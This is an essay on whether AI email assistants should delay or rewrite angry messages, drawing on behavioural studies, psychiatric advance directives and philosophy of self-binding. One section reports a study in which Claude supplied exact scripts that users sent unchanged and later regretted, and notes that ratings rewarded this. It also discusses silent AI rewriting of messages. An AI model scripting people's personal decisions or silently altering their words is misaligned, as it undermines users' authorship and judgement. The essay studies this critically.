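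Employees and managers deal with each other repeatedly. If an employee's furious emails always reach the manager a day late and politely worded, or never arrive, the manager has less reason to avoid provoking them. The employee may also have needed the anger to leave a bad employer, so the calmer choice of staying isn't necessarily the right one. Anyone evaluating message holds should therefore ask senders weeks later whether they are glad of the outcome, instead of counting each cancelled message as a success.

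### Waiting periods for handguns

A better outcome is easier to define for gun purchases, where waiting periods aim to prevent impulsive suicides and shootings in anger. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six US states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all gun purchases in January 2024, and four more states had them for certain types of gun. The waits ranged from three to 14 days.

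Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared gun deaths among states as they adopted and repealed waiting-period laws. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7–11%, and they also reported fewer gun homicides. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* repeats the suicide estimate.

Later evidence is less certain. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used death records from 1979 to 2019 to estimate the effects of several gun laws together. Its best estimate is that waiting periods reduce total gun deaths by 5% within five years, but the plausible range runs from a 12% fall to a 4% rise. The estimated probability of some reduction is 86%.

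Schell and colleagues' best estimate is that gun suicides fell by 2% and gun homicides by 1%, with wide ranges around both. Since these two make up nearly all gun deaths, total gun deaths can't really have fallen by more than either of them. The estimates come from separate models, and the mismatch is a sign of how imprecise they are. The suicide figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 9%, which covers only the lower half of the 7–11% range.

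Waiting periods for gun purchases probably save some lives, though the evidence is stronger that they prevent suicides than homicides. This is slightly discouraging for email, because an angry message is more like a homicide committed in anger at another person. Waiting periods also give the police time to look for people buying guns for someone who isn't allowed to own one, so any fall in homicides might not come from buyers calming down.

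People can also find a substitute for a delayed message more easily than for a delayed gun. Schell and colleagues found little sign that deaths by other means offset the effects of gun laws. An employee whose email program holds a message can send the same words from a phone within a minute. A compulsory hold on messages is therefore likely to work less well than a compulsory wait for a gun, even if anger fades equally fast in both cases.

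### What people do while they wait

Waiting helps an angry person only if the anger fades in the meantime, and some states pass much faster than others. Consumer Affairs Victoria argues that short cooling-off periods suit decisions that people make in a hot state and may regret very soon. They are less suited to slower disappointments, such as losing interest in a gym membership.

Waiting a day did not remove all the anger in the game that Oechssler and colleagues ran. Asked how they had felt when making the final decision, responders with the unfair offer reported more anger than those with the equal one. Reported anger was about the same in the cash and lottery groups. The people who relented may therefore have changed what they paid attention to as much as how they felt. One said that the second time, instead of thinking of the other player, "I thought of nothing but myself."

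Whether people calm down or brood over a grievance while they wait probably also depends on where their attention goes. Grimm and Mengel's responders spent their ten minutes on questions about their favourite colour, on puzzles or on their views about social justice. The topic made no detectable difference, though each group was small. All of them had something else to do, so the experiment didn't test the effect of spending ten minutes staring at the offer. The employee would have the draft, the manager's last email and perhaps an equally angry colleague, all of which could keep their attention on the grievance.

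Writing a message without sending it can help or hurt. In *The Words That Can't Be Shared*, Yin and Xiao (2026) interviewed 20 people who had written messages to friends, partners, relatives or teachers but not sent them. One woman deliberately writes out everything her husband has done to annoy her, leaves the message unsent and rereads it when she has time. She said that writing reminds her who he is and why she is in the relationship. Another had found that sending such messages at once led to bigger arguments, and her partner encouraged her to write first.

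Other people got stuck. One participant had spent years wondering whether to send a message to a relative, and said it was easier to imagine what could go wrong than what would follow a kind reply. Another repeatedly wanted to text a friend about the same problem but held back, and eventually lost the friendship. A third wrote an angry letter to a former partner, believing he wouldn't care, but later felt sure he would have cried if he had read it.

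These interviews can't show how often holding back helps, because Yin and Xiao recruited people because they had unsent messages. Someone who waited an hour, sent the message and was glad of it would not have qualified. The accounts show that leaving a message unsent can also do harm, and that a delay can prolong a quarrel if it only gives the sender more time to go over it.

Most participants wrote in a separate notes app, where they felt further from the recipient and couldn't send the message by accident. An email program could copy this by hiding the held draft until morning. Leaving it on the screen with a countdown would do little to distract the user.

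### From five seconds to a night

An undo window of five to 30 seconds works like a very short right to cancel, because the message goes out unless the sender acts. It suits slips such as a wrong address, but nothing in the bargaining experiments suggests that anger fades in that time. A few people in the small Facebook study did use a ten-second countdown to think again, but the employee at 23:40 would probably let the message go.

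Grimm and Mengel's evidence suggests that a ten-minute delay might be enough to matter if the sender does something else while waiting. The program should then ask again whether to send the message, since the responders in their study had to make a decision after waiting and couldn't just let an earlier one stand. Ten minutes is a modest delay for an email, but in a chat the other person may have sent five more messages by then, and the held reply may no longer make sense.

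Holding a message overnight has benefits beyond the extra hours. The employee sleeps, which relieves tiredness and some of the anger, and can ask other people for advice in the morning. New information may also arrive, such as an apology from the manager, which the program should show next to the draft. But the employee also has more time to brood, and the one experiment with a full day's wait found a small effect.

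When a program holds a message overnight, how the hold ends matters at least as much as how long it lasts. If the program sends an employee's resignation automatically at 8 a.m., the employee has a right to cancel, but people seldom use such rights. If it waits for confirmation, the employee has to choose to resign a second time the next day. That is a stronger safeguard, but an employee who falls ill or forgets to check may discover a week later that the email was never sent.

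The usual defence of cooling-off rules is that they help impulsive people a great deal and inconvenience everyone else very little. Consumer Affairs Victoria quotes the economist Colin Camerer, who describes the harm to people who don't act impulsively as "an unnecessary three-day wait". This argument is persuasive for cars, which people buy every few years, but much less so for messages. People send dozens of messages a day, and each false alarm delays somebody who had nothing to reconsider.

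Even for rare decisions, people can resent a wait that is supposed to protect them. A 1974 US law made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Some waited much longer, and Sovern recounts that angry buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game, chanting "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Congress later amended the law, and by 2014 the rules required the final disclosures only one business day in advance.

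Delaying an urgent message can cause harm. If an employee's contract counts notice from the end of the month, holding their resignation overnight on the 31st could keep them in the job for another month. Urgent messages also often sound angry. A tone detector would flag a parent's text that says "Don't you dare let him drive the kids home, he's drunk again", and a ten-minute hold could be long enough for the car to leave.

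## What changes when the AI rewrites the message?

A rewrite helps an angry sender with the wording, whereas a hold only gives them time. In the one experiment on couples' quarrels, people who got concrete suggestions reported communicating better. But rewriting has drawbacks that delay does not. Messages feel less like the writers' own, and recipients who learn that an AI helped tend to think less of a kind message.

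### Rewording in couples' quarrels

The couples' app *SpeakSoftly* is based on Nonviolent Communication, a method in which people state what they observed, feel, need and are asking for, without blaming anyone. Its language model looks for personal judgements, labels, commands and accusations, and suggests different wording in a pop-up that only the sender can see. The sender can press "skip" to send the original. The app has no button that swaps in the new text, so a sender who likes the suggestion has to make the changes themselves.

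The researchers compared an ordinary chat with three versions of the app. The first showed only a fixed notice, "Verbal aggression detected". The second, the Neutral Guide, suggested wording in a flat, robotic tone and analyzed both partners' feelings and needs on request. The third, the Empathetic Guide, did the same in a friendly voice and rewarded revisions with thumbs-up emojis and points.

Eighteen couples completed the simulated conflicts, and the researchers analysed 31 of the 36 people, excluding five whose screens were too small. Everyone tried all four conditions. In each, the couple argued for up to 16 minutes about a real, moderately intense disagreement, then rated the conversation on seven-point scales. The median score for behaviour was 5.00 with no intervention, 5.29 with the bare notice and 5.71 with either guide. Both guides did significantly better than no intervention,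 but the bare notice did not. *SpeakSoftly* concludes that angry people need advice on what to write as well as a signal to stop.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the results. The Neutral Guide didn't do significantly better than the bare notice. Only the Empathetic Guide did, and it added warmth, emojis and points to the suggested wording, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. A study of 31 people would also probably miss an effect as small as the 6.4% fall in offensive replies on Twitter, so bare notices may help couples slightly.

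The scores are also self-reported, since the researchers asked people how they had communicated instead of counting hostile messages. Participants could see which version they were using, and an app that awards points for softer wording makes it fairly obvious which answers its designers hope for. One participant admitted typing harsh things on purpose to see what the system would suggest, which is not much like writing during a real quarrel.

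Seven of the couples then used the app for real conflicts over four weeks. They could argue elsewhere about anything too private, and the researchers had too little data to run statistical tests. Although 70% of participants had voted the Empathetic Guide the most effective version, several people said in interviews that its longer messages were easy to ignore in an intense argument. One preferred the Neutral Guide in real life because its advice was short enough to read at a glance. The wording people like best in a laboratory may be too long for a real argument.

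### When people send an AI's script

*SpeakSoftly* edits messages that people have already written, but many people ask a chatbot to write the message for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

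One risk the study looked for was "action distortion", in which a user acts in a way that doesn't fit their own values because an AI made the choice or supplied the words. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for this, the most common pattern was complete scripting, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges per conversation. Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. The users sent the messages with little or no change and came back for more.

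In another group of about 50 cases, people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Some said "It wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Some of the messages led to worse quarrels or to the recipient blocking the sender.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for action distortion. Signs that it had happened appeared in 0.018%, or about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. The rates were much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion in the study (action distortion, false beliefs and borrowed moral judgements).

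Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential harm because a transcript rarely contains the evidence needed to establish actual harm. A transcript shows how much of the decision the user handed over, but judging whether a breakup text misrepresented its sender requires knowing what the sender valued and whether they sent it. The researchers saw each conversation separately, and few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. The 0.018% figure for actual harm is therefore probably an undercount, while the figures for potential harm must include many people who sent a script and were happy with it. The study also had no comparison with messages that people wrote unaided, which they sometimes regret too.

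In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where users had visibly acted on the AI's words and regretted it. People apparently like a ready-made script when they get it, but some change their minds after using it, so an immediate thumbs-up gives designers a poor measure of whether users will later endorse the help.

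A company that trained its assistant on those ratings alone might teach it to produce more scripts. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores candidate answers during training, on prompts designed to get an AI to take over. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of responses that took over. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the scores still did little to discourage the behaviour.

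### What the sender gains and loses

The case for rewriting is that many people know what they feel but can't find the words. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. They argue that people can hand over the work of putting a feeling into language a partner can take in, but not the work of having the feeling. Many users defended themselves in similar terms. One was sorry but couldn't apologise without sounding defensive. Another compared the practice to choosing a greeting card.

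Some people need this help much more than others. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions daters with social anxiety or language barriers. In *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people used an AI writing tool to answer posts from online mental health communities, where many members want to help but stay silent because they fear saying the wrong thing. The tool made replying less of a burden and gave participants more confidence. When someone would otherwise send nothing, a kind message written with AI help is usually better, even if it is slightly generic.

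Feeling and wording are not always separable, though. One person in Wang and Luppi's collection couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they started typing to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. This may have been a real insight, but it also means that suggested words can influence what people think they feel. If a program says the resignation email expresses "feeling undervalued", a tired employee might accept that description even though the complaint is really about unpaid overtime.

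A rewrite can also remove anger that the sender meant. In interviews before the *SpeakSoftly* trial, one woman described a partner who made excuses for forgetting their anniversary. She admitted that she habitually threatened to break up, because he only saw how serious the matter was and apologised when she did. It's a bad habit, but he understood from her anger what he had missed when she put it more mildly.

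The app's definition of aggression includes accusations, and an accusation can be true. Suppose the resignation email includes the sentence "You cut my hours after I reported the safety fault." An assistant might propose "I have not always felt supported in my role." The new sentence is more polite, but it omits the only factual claim in the paragraph. The employee may later need to show that they made that claim in writing. A good rewrite would remove the insults and keep the allegation, but telling them apart requires information about the dispute that a tone detector doesn't have.

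People also lose some of their own voice. Users in Wang and Luppi's collection described AI versions as smoother and more like therapy than their own drafts, and one recipient said the long, emotional messages had all begun to sound identical. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured this loss from the writer's perspective with 176 people. Each wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with AI help available. The AI helped with one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked.

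Writers' sense that the text was theirs fell by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale when they used AI suggestions. Matching the suggestions to a sample of the person's earlier writing restored about 0.43 points. The AI might not account for the whole drop, because the tasks done with and without it differed, and a cover letter may feel less personal than an email even without AI. The estimate of the gain from matching is more reliable because it compares people who did the same tasks. Writers with matched suggestions also used more of the AI's text, so a program that imitates its user well may write more of the message while the user notices less.

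In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who used AI to answer posts sceptical of vaccines rated their replies as more effective, but less authentic, than people who wrote alone rated theirs. Writers can therefore recognise the tradeoff. It may be acceptable in a public argument about vaccines, where the writer wants to persuade strangers, but less so in an apology to a spouse, where sounding authentic is a large part of being effective.

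The evidence is thinnest on whether people lose the ability to handle hard conversations. The worry is that if writing with AI is convenient, people will practise less and get worse, an argument that *A perishable ability?* (2025) asks ChatGPT to make. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always a loss of power, since someone with GPS hardly needs to navigate by the stars. They think the loss matters when the skill is essential to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. Telling a partner what hurt seems to be such a skill, because people partly work out what hurt them by working out how to say it.

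Some *SpeakSoftly* users said they had become more careful with their words outside the app, which is the opposite of skill loss, and one had started reading about Nonviolent Communication independently. These people had to revise their own messages, whereas the users who repeatedly came back to Claude for romantic lines were mostly copying. It would make sense if people learned from revising but not from copying. To test this, researchers would need to take the tool away after some months and see how people manage without it, which none of these studies did.

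### What recipients make of an AI's words

The effort someone puts into a personal message gives the recipient a reason to believe what it says. When someone takes care over an apology, for example, that suggests they are sorry. AI help weakens this evidence because a person who isn't sorry can now produce an equally good apology in seconds.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how readers respond. In the larger of their two experiments, 280 people imagined receiving a message from a friend after a neighbourhood event. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it, while others saw the same words without the label. They then rated how warm the friend seemed, from 1 to 7:

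| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made thanks and apologies seem markedly less warm, but it did not make boasts or blame seem colder. The small rises in those two rows could be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of character, rather than treating the use of AI as a sign of bad character. Asked why the friend had used AI, participants most often guessed that he needed help finding the words, and very few thought he didn't care.

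So if the manager knows that an AI softened the resignation email, the employee will get less credit for its courtesy. But if the employee uses an AI to write an angry email, the manager may not hold the anger against the employee any more than if the employee had written it unaided, and might even take it less seriously. An employee who wants the manager to take the complaint seriously therefore has some reason to write it without AI.

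Most recipients, however, don't know whether AI wrote a message, and don't seem to wonder. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a friend's thank-you note or a job application. The readers then rated their impressions of Alex, on a scale where zero was roughly the average. Those told that Alex had written every word gave 0.39, and those told that a chatbot had written all of it gave −0.94. Readers told nothing about authorship gave 0.43, so they apparently assumed Alex had written the email. Telling readers that either was possible lowered the score only to 0.13. Yet 46% of the readers had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

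The data date from November 2024, and people may have grown warier since. The test was also harsh, because readers who learned of the AI also learned that Alex had not changed a word. Lighter help seems to do less damage. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less ready to forgive, but minded less if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar.

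Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 Japanese participants rate a text's author before and after being told how much of the text an AI had supposedly written or edited. They varied the stated amount. Trust and liking generally fell, most sharply for social and interpersonal writing, but readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Asking people the same questions again right after the disclosure encourages them to change their answers, so the falls are probably exaggerated.

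In real relationships, the reaction depends a good deal on what the recipient thinks the AI did. Wang and Luppi describe a wife who discovered that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her and months of his apologies. The top commenter on her post considered the lying worse than the use of AI. Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided that it showed he cared. Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones, partly because the researchers searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which mostly find people with a grievance.

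*From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had all used AI for communication advice. Most of them saw another person's use of it as a sign of effort, and one nearly cried on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. Because they used AI this way themselves, they were bound to be more sympathetic than the wife, but the cases also differ. The mother took advice about her daughter, which a recipient can reasonably see as extra work on the relationship. The husband had the AI do the writing and hid it, which a recipient can reasonably see as less work on the relationship.

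Wang and Luppi report an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which briefly disclosing the AI's help only partly made up for the loss of apparent effort and authenticity. Senders who admit to the help are therefore judged more harshly than those who hide it and aren't found out. People who never use AI may be affected too. Kim and colleagues' participants expected that if writing tools became common in their communities, readers would start to doubt messages written without AI.

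### Who wrote it?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study judged authorship by how much of the text came from the AI, whether the intention was theirs, and whether they had the final say over the wording. By those criteria, the sender can still be the author if the AI suggests a rewrite, but not if it rewrites the message silently, except in trivial cases such as a corrected typo.

Asking for a suggestion does not guarantee that the sender will feel the message is their own. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment requested every sentence they were offered and still felt that the text was less theirs. The people who told Claude "it wasn't me" had generally gone to it for help. A sender who asks for help wants it at that moment but may have only a vague idea of what to say. A fluent draft is easy to accept, so the sender may barely exercise their final say over the message.

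An unrequested suggestion may preserve more of the sender's authorship if it arrives after they have written a full draft, as it does in *SpeakSoftly*. The sender has already decided what they mean and can compare the two versions. Participants in that study mostly reworked their messages in their own words instead of copying the suggestions. But the suggestion comes with a verdict that the draft is aggressive, and an unsure sender might defer to that verdict. Suggestions can also shift the writer's opinions, whether or not the writer asked for them. Who writes first may matter more than who asks, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments compared requested and unrequested suggestions on the same message.

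If the AI rewrites a message silently, the sender can't compare versions, restore a deleted allegation or tell the recipient that an AI was involved. NYIT's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) found that people often feel guilty when they pass off an AI's heartfelt words as their own. The sender avoids that guilt here only because they don't know about the rewrite. On Zhu and Molnar's evidence, the manager probably wouldn't suspect anything either. If the program had replaced the employee's insults with a warm paragraph about the team, the manager might write back to say how touched everyone was, and the employee wouldn't know what the reply referred to.

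## Can people authorise an AI to stop them later?

A person can validly ask an AI to delay some of their later messages, even if they object at the time, provided they understand the arrangement and the delay is short. An agreement that lets the AI stop a message permanently is much harder to justify.

The classic case of self-binding, or precommitment, is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without following their song to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard illustration of the idea. But an email assistant rarely knows as much as the crew did. Their job was unusually easy because they knew what the song did to people, and nothing Ulysses shouted from the mast could have told them anything new.

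### Which self should the program obey?

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) distinguishes ordinary changes of mood from real conflicts between what a person wants now and what they will want later. Someone who isn't hungry after breakfast can still plan dinner sensibly. But someone who asks for a hotel room without a television, knowing they will want to watch the late film, is trying to frustrate their own later wishes. Schelling says such people behave as if two selves took turns in command.

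In familiar cases, bystanders side with the calm self. Schelling notes that people expect a friend to stop a drunk person from quitting a job. This makes sense because the calm choice is more likely to reflect settled values. A calm employee can think about the rent and their whole history with the manager, while an angry one thinks mostly about the latest insult. An employee who has sent furious emails before also knows how that anger usually ends.

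But people also misjudge things when they are calm. Schelling admits that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is already awake, so the self that prefers to stay in bed has no say. The employee who installs a hold at noon has not recently been humiliated and, on Loewenstein's account, will underestimate how that feels. Calm can also reflect timidity. Schelling describes a person who speaks frankly about an employer only when drunk, and whose sober self "never had the courage to speak out". If the employee has wanted to leave for months, they may need to be angry to write the email.

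Schelling reports Elster's suggestion for choosing between the two selves. Typically one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster takes this as a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. This test favours the employee at noon over the one at 23:40. That seems right for most outbursts, but the test measures foresight, and a frightened person can plan very carefully to avoid ever confronting anybody.

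Schelling suspects that looking for the authentic self is a mistake, because both selves may be authentic. The problem is then how to treat them fairly. Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, goes further and argues that a person's day self and night self can be separate units of moral concern, even though they share a body, psychology and life story. If so, the employee at noon has no more right to dictate to the employee at 23:40 than to a colleague. But fairness also limits what the night self may do, because the day self will have to look for another job.

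The later self has a stronger case if their values have changed permanently. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks for her consent, and she refuses.

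Parfit approves of her refusal. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he had already described the "connectedness" between a person at different times, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. These links can weaken until an earlier self is rather like another person. On this view, the young man to whom the wife gave her promise no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it.

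Beck objects that the argument defeats itself. If the two selves are so separate, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance, and on Parfit's own view nobody can bind another person by a promise. This objection seems right, because the more the husband has changed, the less right his younger self had to control the land, even though the change also makes him less able to release his wife from her promise.

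The resignation email differs from this case because noon and 23:40 are less than twelve hours apart, and the employee is plainly the same person. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that duties to oneself are best understood as owed to one's present self, who can waive them, although they can still give that self a reason to comply. The law doesn't help the earlier self either. Schelling points out that nobody can make a legally binding promise to themselves, and a weight-loss resort can't hold a guest who demands to leave, even if the guest had asked it to.

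The program therefore needs some other reason to ignore "send it now". The best one is doubt about whether the employee has really decided. A drunk person who demands their car keys back does not release a friend from a promise to keep them. Anger is weaker evidence of bad judgement than drink, so it justifies delaying the message to see whether the demand lasts, but not blocking it permanently. The employee at 23:40 has a frustrating night but can still resign in the morning.

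The employee's gratitude the next day would not settle the matter, because it would come from another calm self. Schelling raises the same doubt about a film of *Moby-Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down and cauterise his leg while he begs them to stop. He first thought that anyone in Ahab's place would thank the sailors afterwards, but then wondered what this would prove, since the person giving thanks no longer faces the hot iron.

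### How people fare with their own contracts

Few people accept strict self-binding contracts, and many who do then break them. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract for smokers in the Philippines who wanted to quit. Smokers who signed paid money into a bank account for six months and got it back only if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. Otherwise the bank gave it to charity. The bank offered the contract to randomly chosen smokers, and 11% signed. They put in an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income, and 66% of them failed.

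The offer still seems to have helped. In surprise tests at 12 months, smokers who received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which roughly 9–15% had quit. The top of that range looks high, because signers who passed at six months made up less than 4% of everyone offered the contract, and some would presumably have quit anyway. Two of the researchers disclosed roles at a company that offers commitment contracts.

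Giné and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. Signers may have overestimated their willpower, or they may have understood their weakness and used the contract for one serious attempt among several. Another trial in the Philippines points towards the first explanation. In *When Commitment Fails*, John studied a savings account whose customers chose their own instalments and default penalty. John explained in a World Bank post, published under the name Hofmann, that anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid the penalty.

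*When Commitment Fails* reports that average bank savings rose a good deal, but 55% of customers defaulted and lost money. John argues that people who only partly understand their weakness choose a penalty too small to change their behaviour, and then pay it, while people who understand it fully either choose a large enough penalty or decline the contract. The data fit this account, since customers who seemed more aware of their impatience were less likely to sign up, chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

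Signing up is therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge. The employee might make the same mistake by choosing a hold that is too easy to escape, although an ineffective hold would waste only a little time and no savings.

Milder tools attract more users. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on their phone apps. Of these, 89% did, and their use of social media, browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits and expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

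If participants had kept to their limits, they would have used their phones for 53 fewer minutes a day than before. The actual fall was smaller, mainly because most versions of the app let people "snooze" a limit and carry on. About half of the time saved went to other apps, where people were less likely to have set limits. Participants without limits kept underestimating their future phone use, even after the researchers reminded them of their past use. People seem to know they have a problem with self-control but underestimate its size.

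Other studies of phone limits have had mixed results. ScienceAlert describes a 35-day trial of 149 volunteers in which phone use fell further on average among people who chose their own targets. Zimmermann and Sobolev's *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* found that self-set limits reduced use less, and more gradually, than turning the screen grey. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* reports experiments in which people who set limits spent more time than people without any, unless the limits were very low. Participants felt better about time that fell below their limit, so they may have treated the limit as an allowance. An employee might similarly assume that any email the program lets through is fine.

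### Advance consent in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients write self-binding directives while they are well, consenting to hospital admission and treatment during a later episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. The stakes are far higher than with email, and anger is not a mental illness. But many of these patients have been both well and ill, and some have had doctors overrule them, so their opinions on self-binding should count for more than most people's guesses.

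Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used a survey of 932 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Asked whether a self-binding statement was a good idea, 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. The researchers analysed 565 written explanations, 463 of them from supporters. Of these supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Only 13% of the supporters mentioned practical benefits such as lower risk.

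Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan being out of date by the time anyone used it. Two-fifths thought that their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell, and the same share objected on grounds such as rights and respect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another said that mania was happy and productive, and moved their life on in ways that hospital could not. That argument is close to the best case for letting the employee resign at 23:40. Another opponent, who had a controlling family, feared a permanent commitment.

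The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think such statements are a good idea. People who approve of the idea also may not sign a directive. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that 88% wanted to plan their care in advance but 64% had not done so. Interest in self-binding was associated with having experienced compulsory treatment and with trusting mental health services. Email users who distrust the company running their assistant may likewise be unwilling, with some reason, to give it this power.

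Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). A comparison of three countries with the same title (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the current rules. The patient writes the directive with a mental health professional, and an independent physician checks that the patient is capable of deciding. The directive must specify the circumstances that trigger treatment, the treatment, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which is too slow for a crisis.

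### What makes the agreement valid?

The Dutch rules are a good model for messages, except that holding an email hardly requires a physician's involvement. Consent to later interference should be informed, specific and freely given, and the person should be able to withdraw it when calm.

To give informed consent, the employee needs to know what the program would do. It could search the past year's sent mail and show which messages it would have held, including the harmless ones. The employee would learn far more from this than from a description of the feature. Some people might then decide against using it, which is fine.

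Specific consent covers only the interference the user named. Permission to hold resignation emails doesn't allow an AI to rewrite them, tell the user's friends about them, or hold other emails, such as complaints about unpaid overtime.

Schelling's strongest worry about enforceable vows is that powerful people will demand them. A Los Angeles judge offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of jail if she agreed to sterilisation. An employer could apply milder pressure by asking staff to switch on an "anger guard" as a sign of professionalism, so that anyone who refused would seem to have something to hide. Consent is free only if refusing has no bad consequences for the employee, so the manager shouldn't know whether the employee has a guard.

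Withdrawal is the difficult condition, because the employee needs a way out of the agreement, but the agreement does very little if they can cancel it instantly at 23:40. The phone-limit app dealt with this by making changes take effect the next day. A similar rule for email would let the employee end the agreement during working hours without giving a reason, but not in the middle of an outburst.

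A setting that is on by default does not meet these conditions. An employee who has never opened the settings menu may approve of the hold or may not know that it exists, and the operator can't tell which. Announcing the feature would help people understand it, but an employee who doesn't respond to the announcement still hasn't asked for the hold.

A clause in the terms of service is usually a worse way to get consent than asking the user directly. Companies write such clauses broadly enough to cover features they haven't built yet, and users generally can't refuse them or withdraw later without giving up the whole mailbox. An operator may have other grounds for holding messages by default, but it can't claim that the user asked for it. It could get real consent by asking at noon the day after a late-night message, "Would you like me to hold messages like last night's in future?"

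### The employee's contract

Suppose the employee writes this agreement after an earlier outburst:

> From 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., hold any message to my manager or the personnel department that says I am leaving or insults anyone. Apply this to all my connected accounts. Tell me at once when you hold something. Hide the draft, and ask me at 8 a.m. whether to send it. Don't send it without my answer, reword it or show it to anyone. If I want it sent sooner, make me wait 20 minutes and then ask me again. Let through anything about someone's safety. I can change or end this agreement between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, and the change takes effect the next day. The agreement expires after six months.

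These terms are only a plausible starting point, but each deals with a known problem. The short list of recipients reduces false alarms, since the employee's late-night messages to friends go out as usual. Covering all connected accounts makes it harder to switch to another app, as the phone users did. The employee can still ring the manager at midnight, and the program shouldn't try to prevent that.

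The trigger depends mostly on the hour, the recipient and the subject, which the program can check. Scholten and colleagues found that people with experience of psychiatric directives worried about unclear instructions and about judging whether a patient had lost the capacity to decide. An email program is much less able to judge capacity, but this trigger doesn't require it to. The trigger would also catch a polite resignation that a tone detector would miss. The part about insults still requires judgement, and an employee who finds it unreliable should drop it.

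Sometimes the employee wants to resign even when calm. If they send the email at two in the afternoon, the agreement doesn't apply and the email goes out immediately. If they have been preparing the resignation for weeks and expect to finish it late in the evening, the program could let them mark the draft as "decided" during the day, so that no hold applies to it. This would also help with notice periods that end at midnight, provided the employee remembers to mark the draft beforehand.

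People don't foresee every emergency, and Schelling warns that any exception must be hard to abuse but still usable when someone needs it. If the employee says a message concerns safety, the program should send it, because wrongly holding a warning about a gas leak at work could kill someone, whereas wrongly releasing an insult that the employee called urgent would embarrass the employee. The program should also tell the employee about every hold, so that they can telephone instead.

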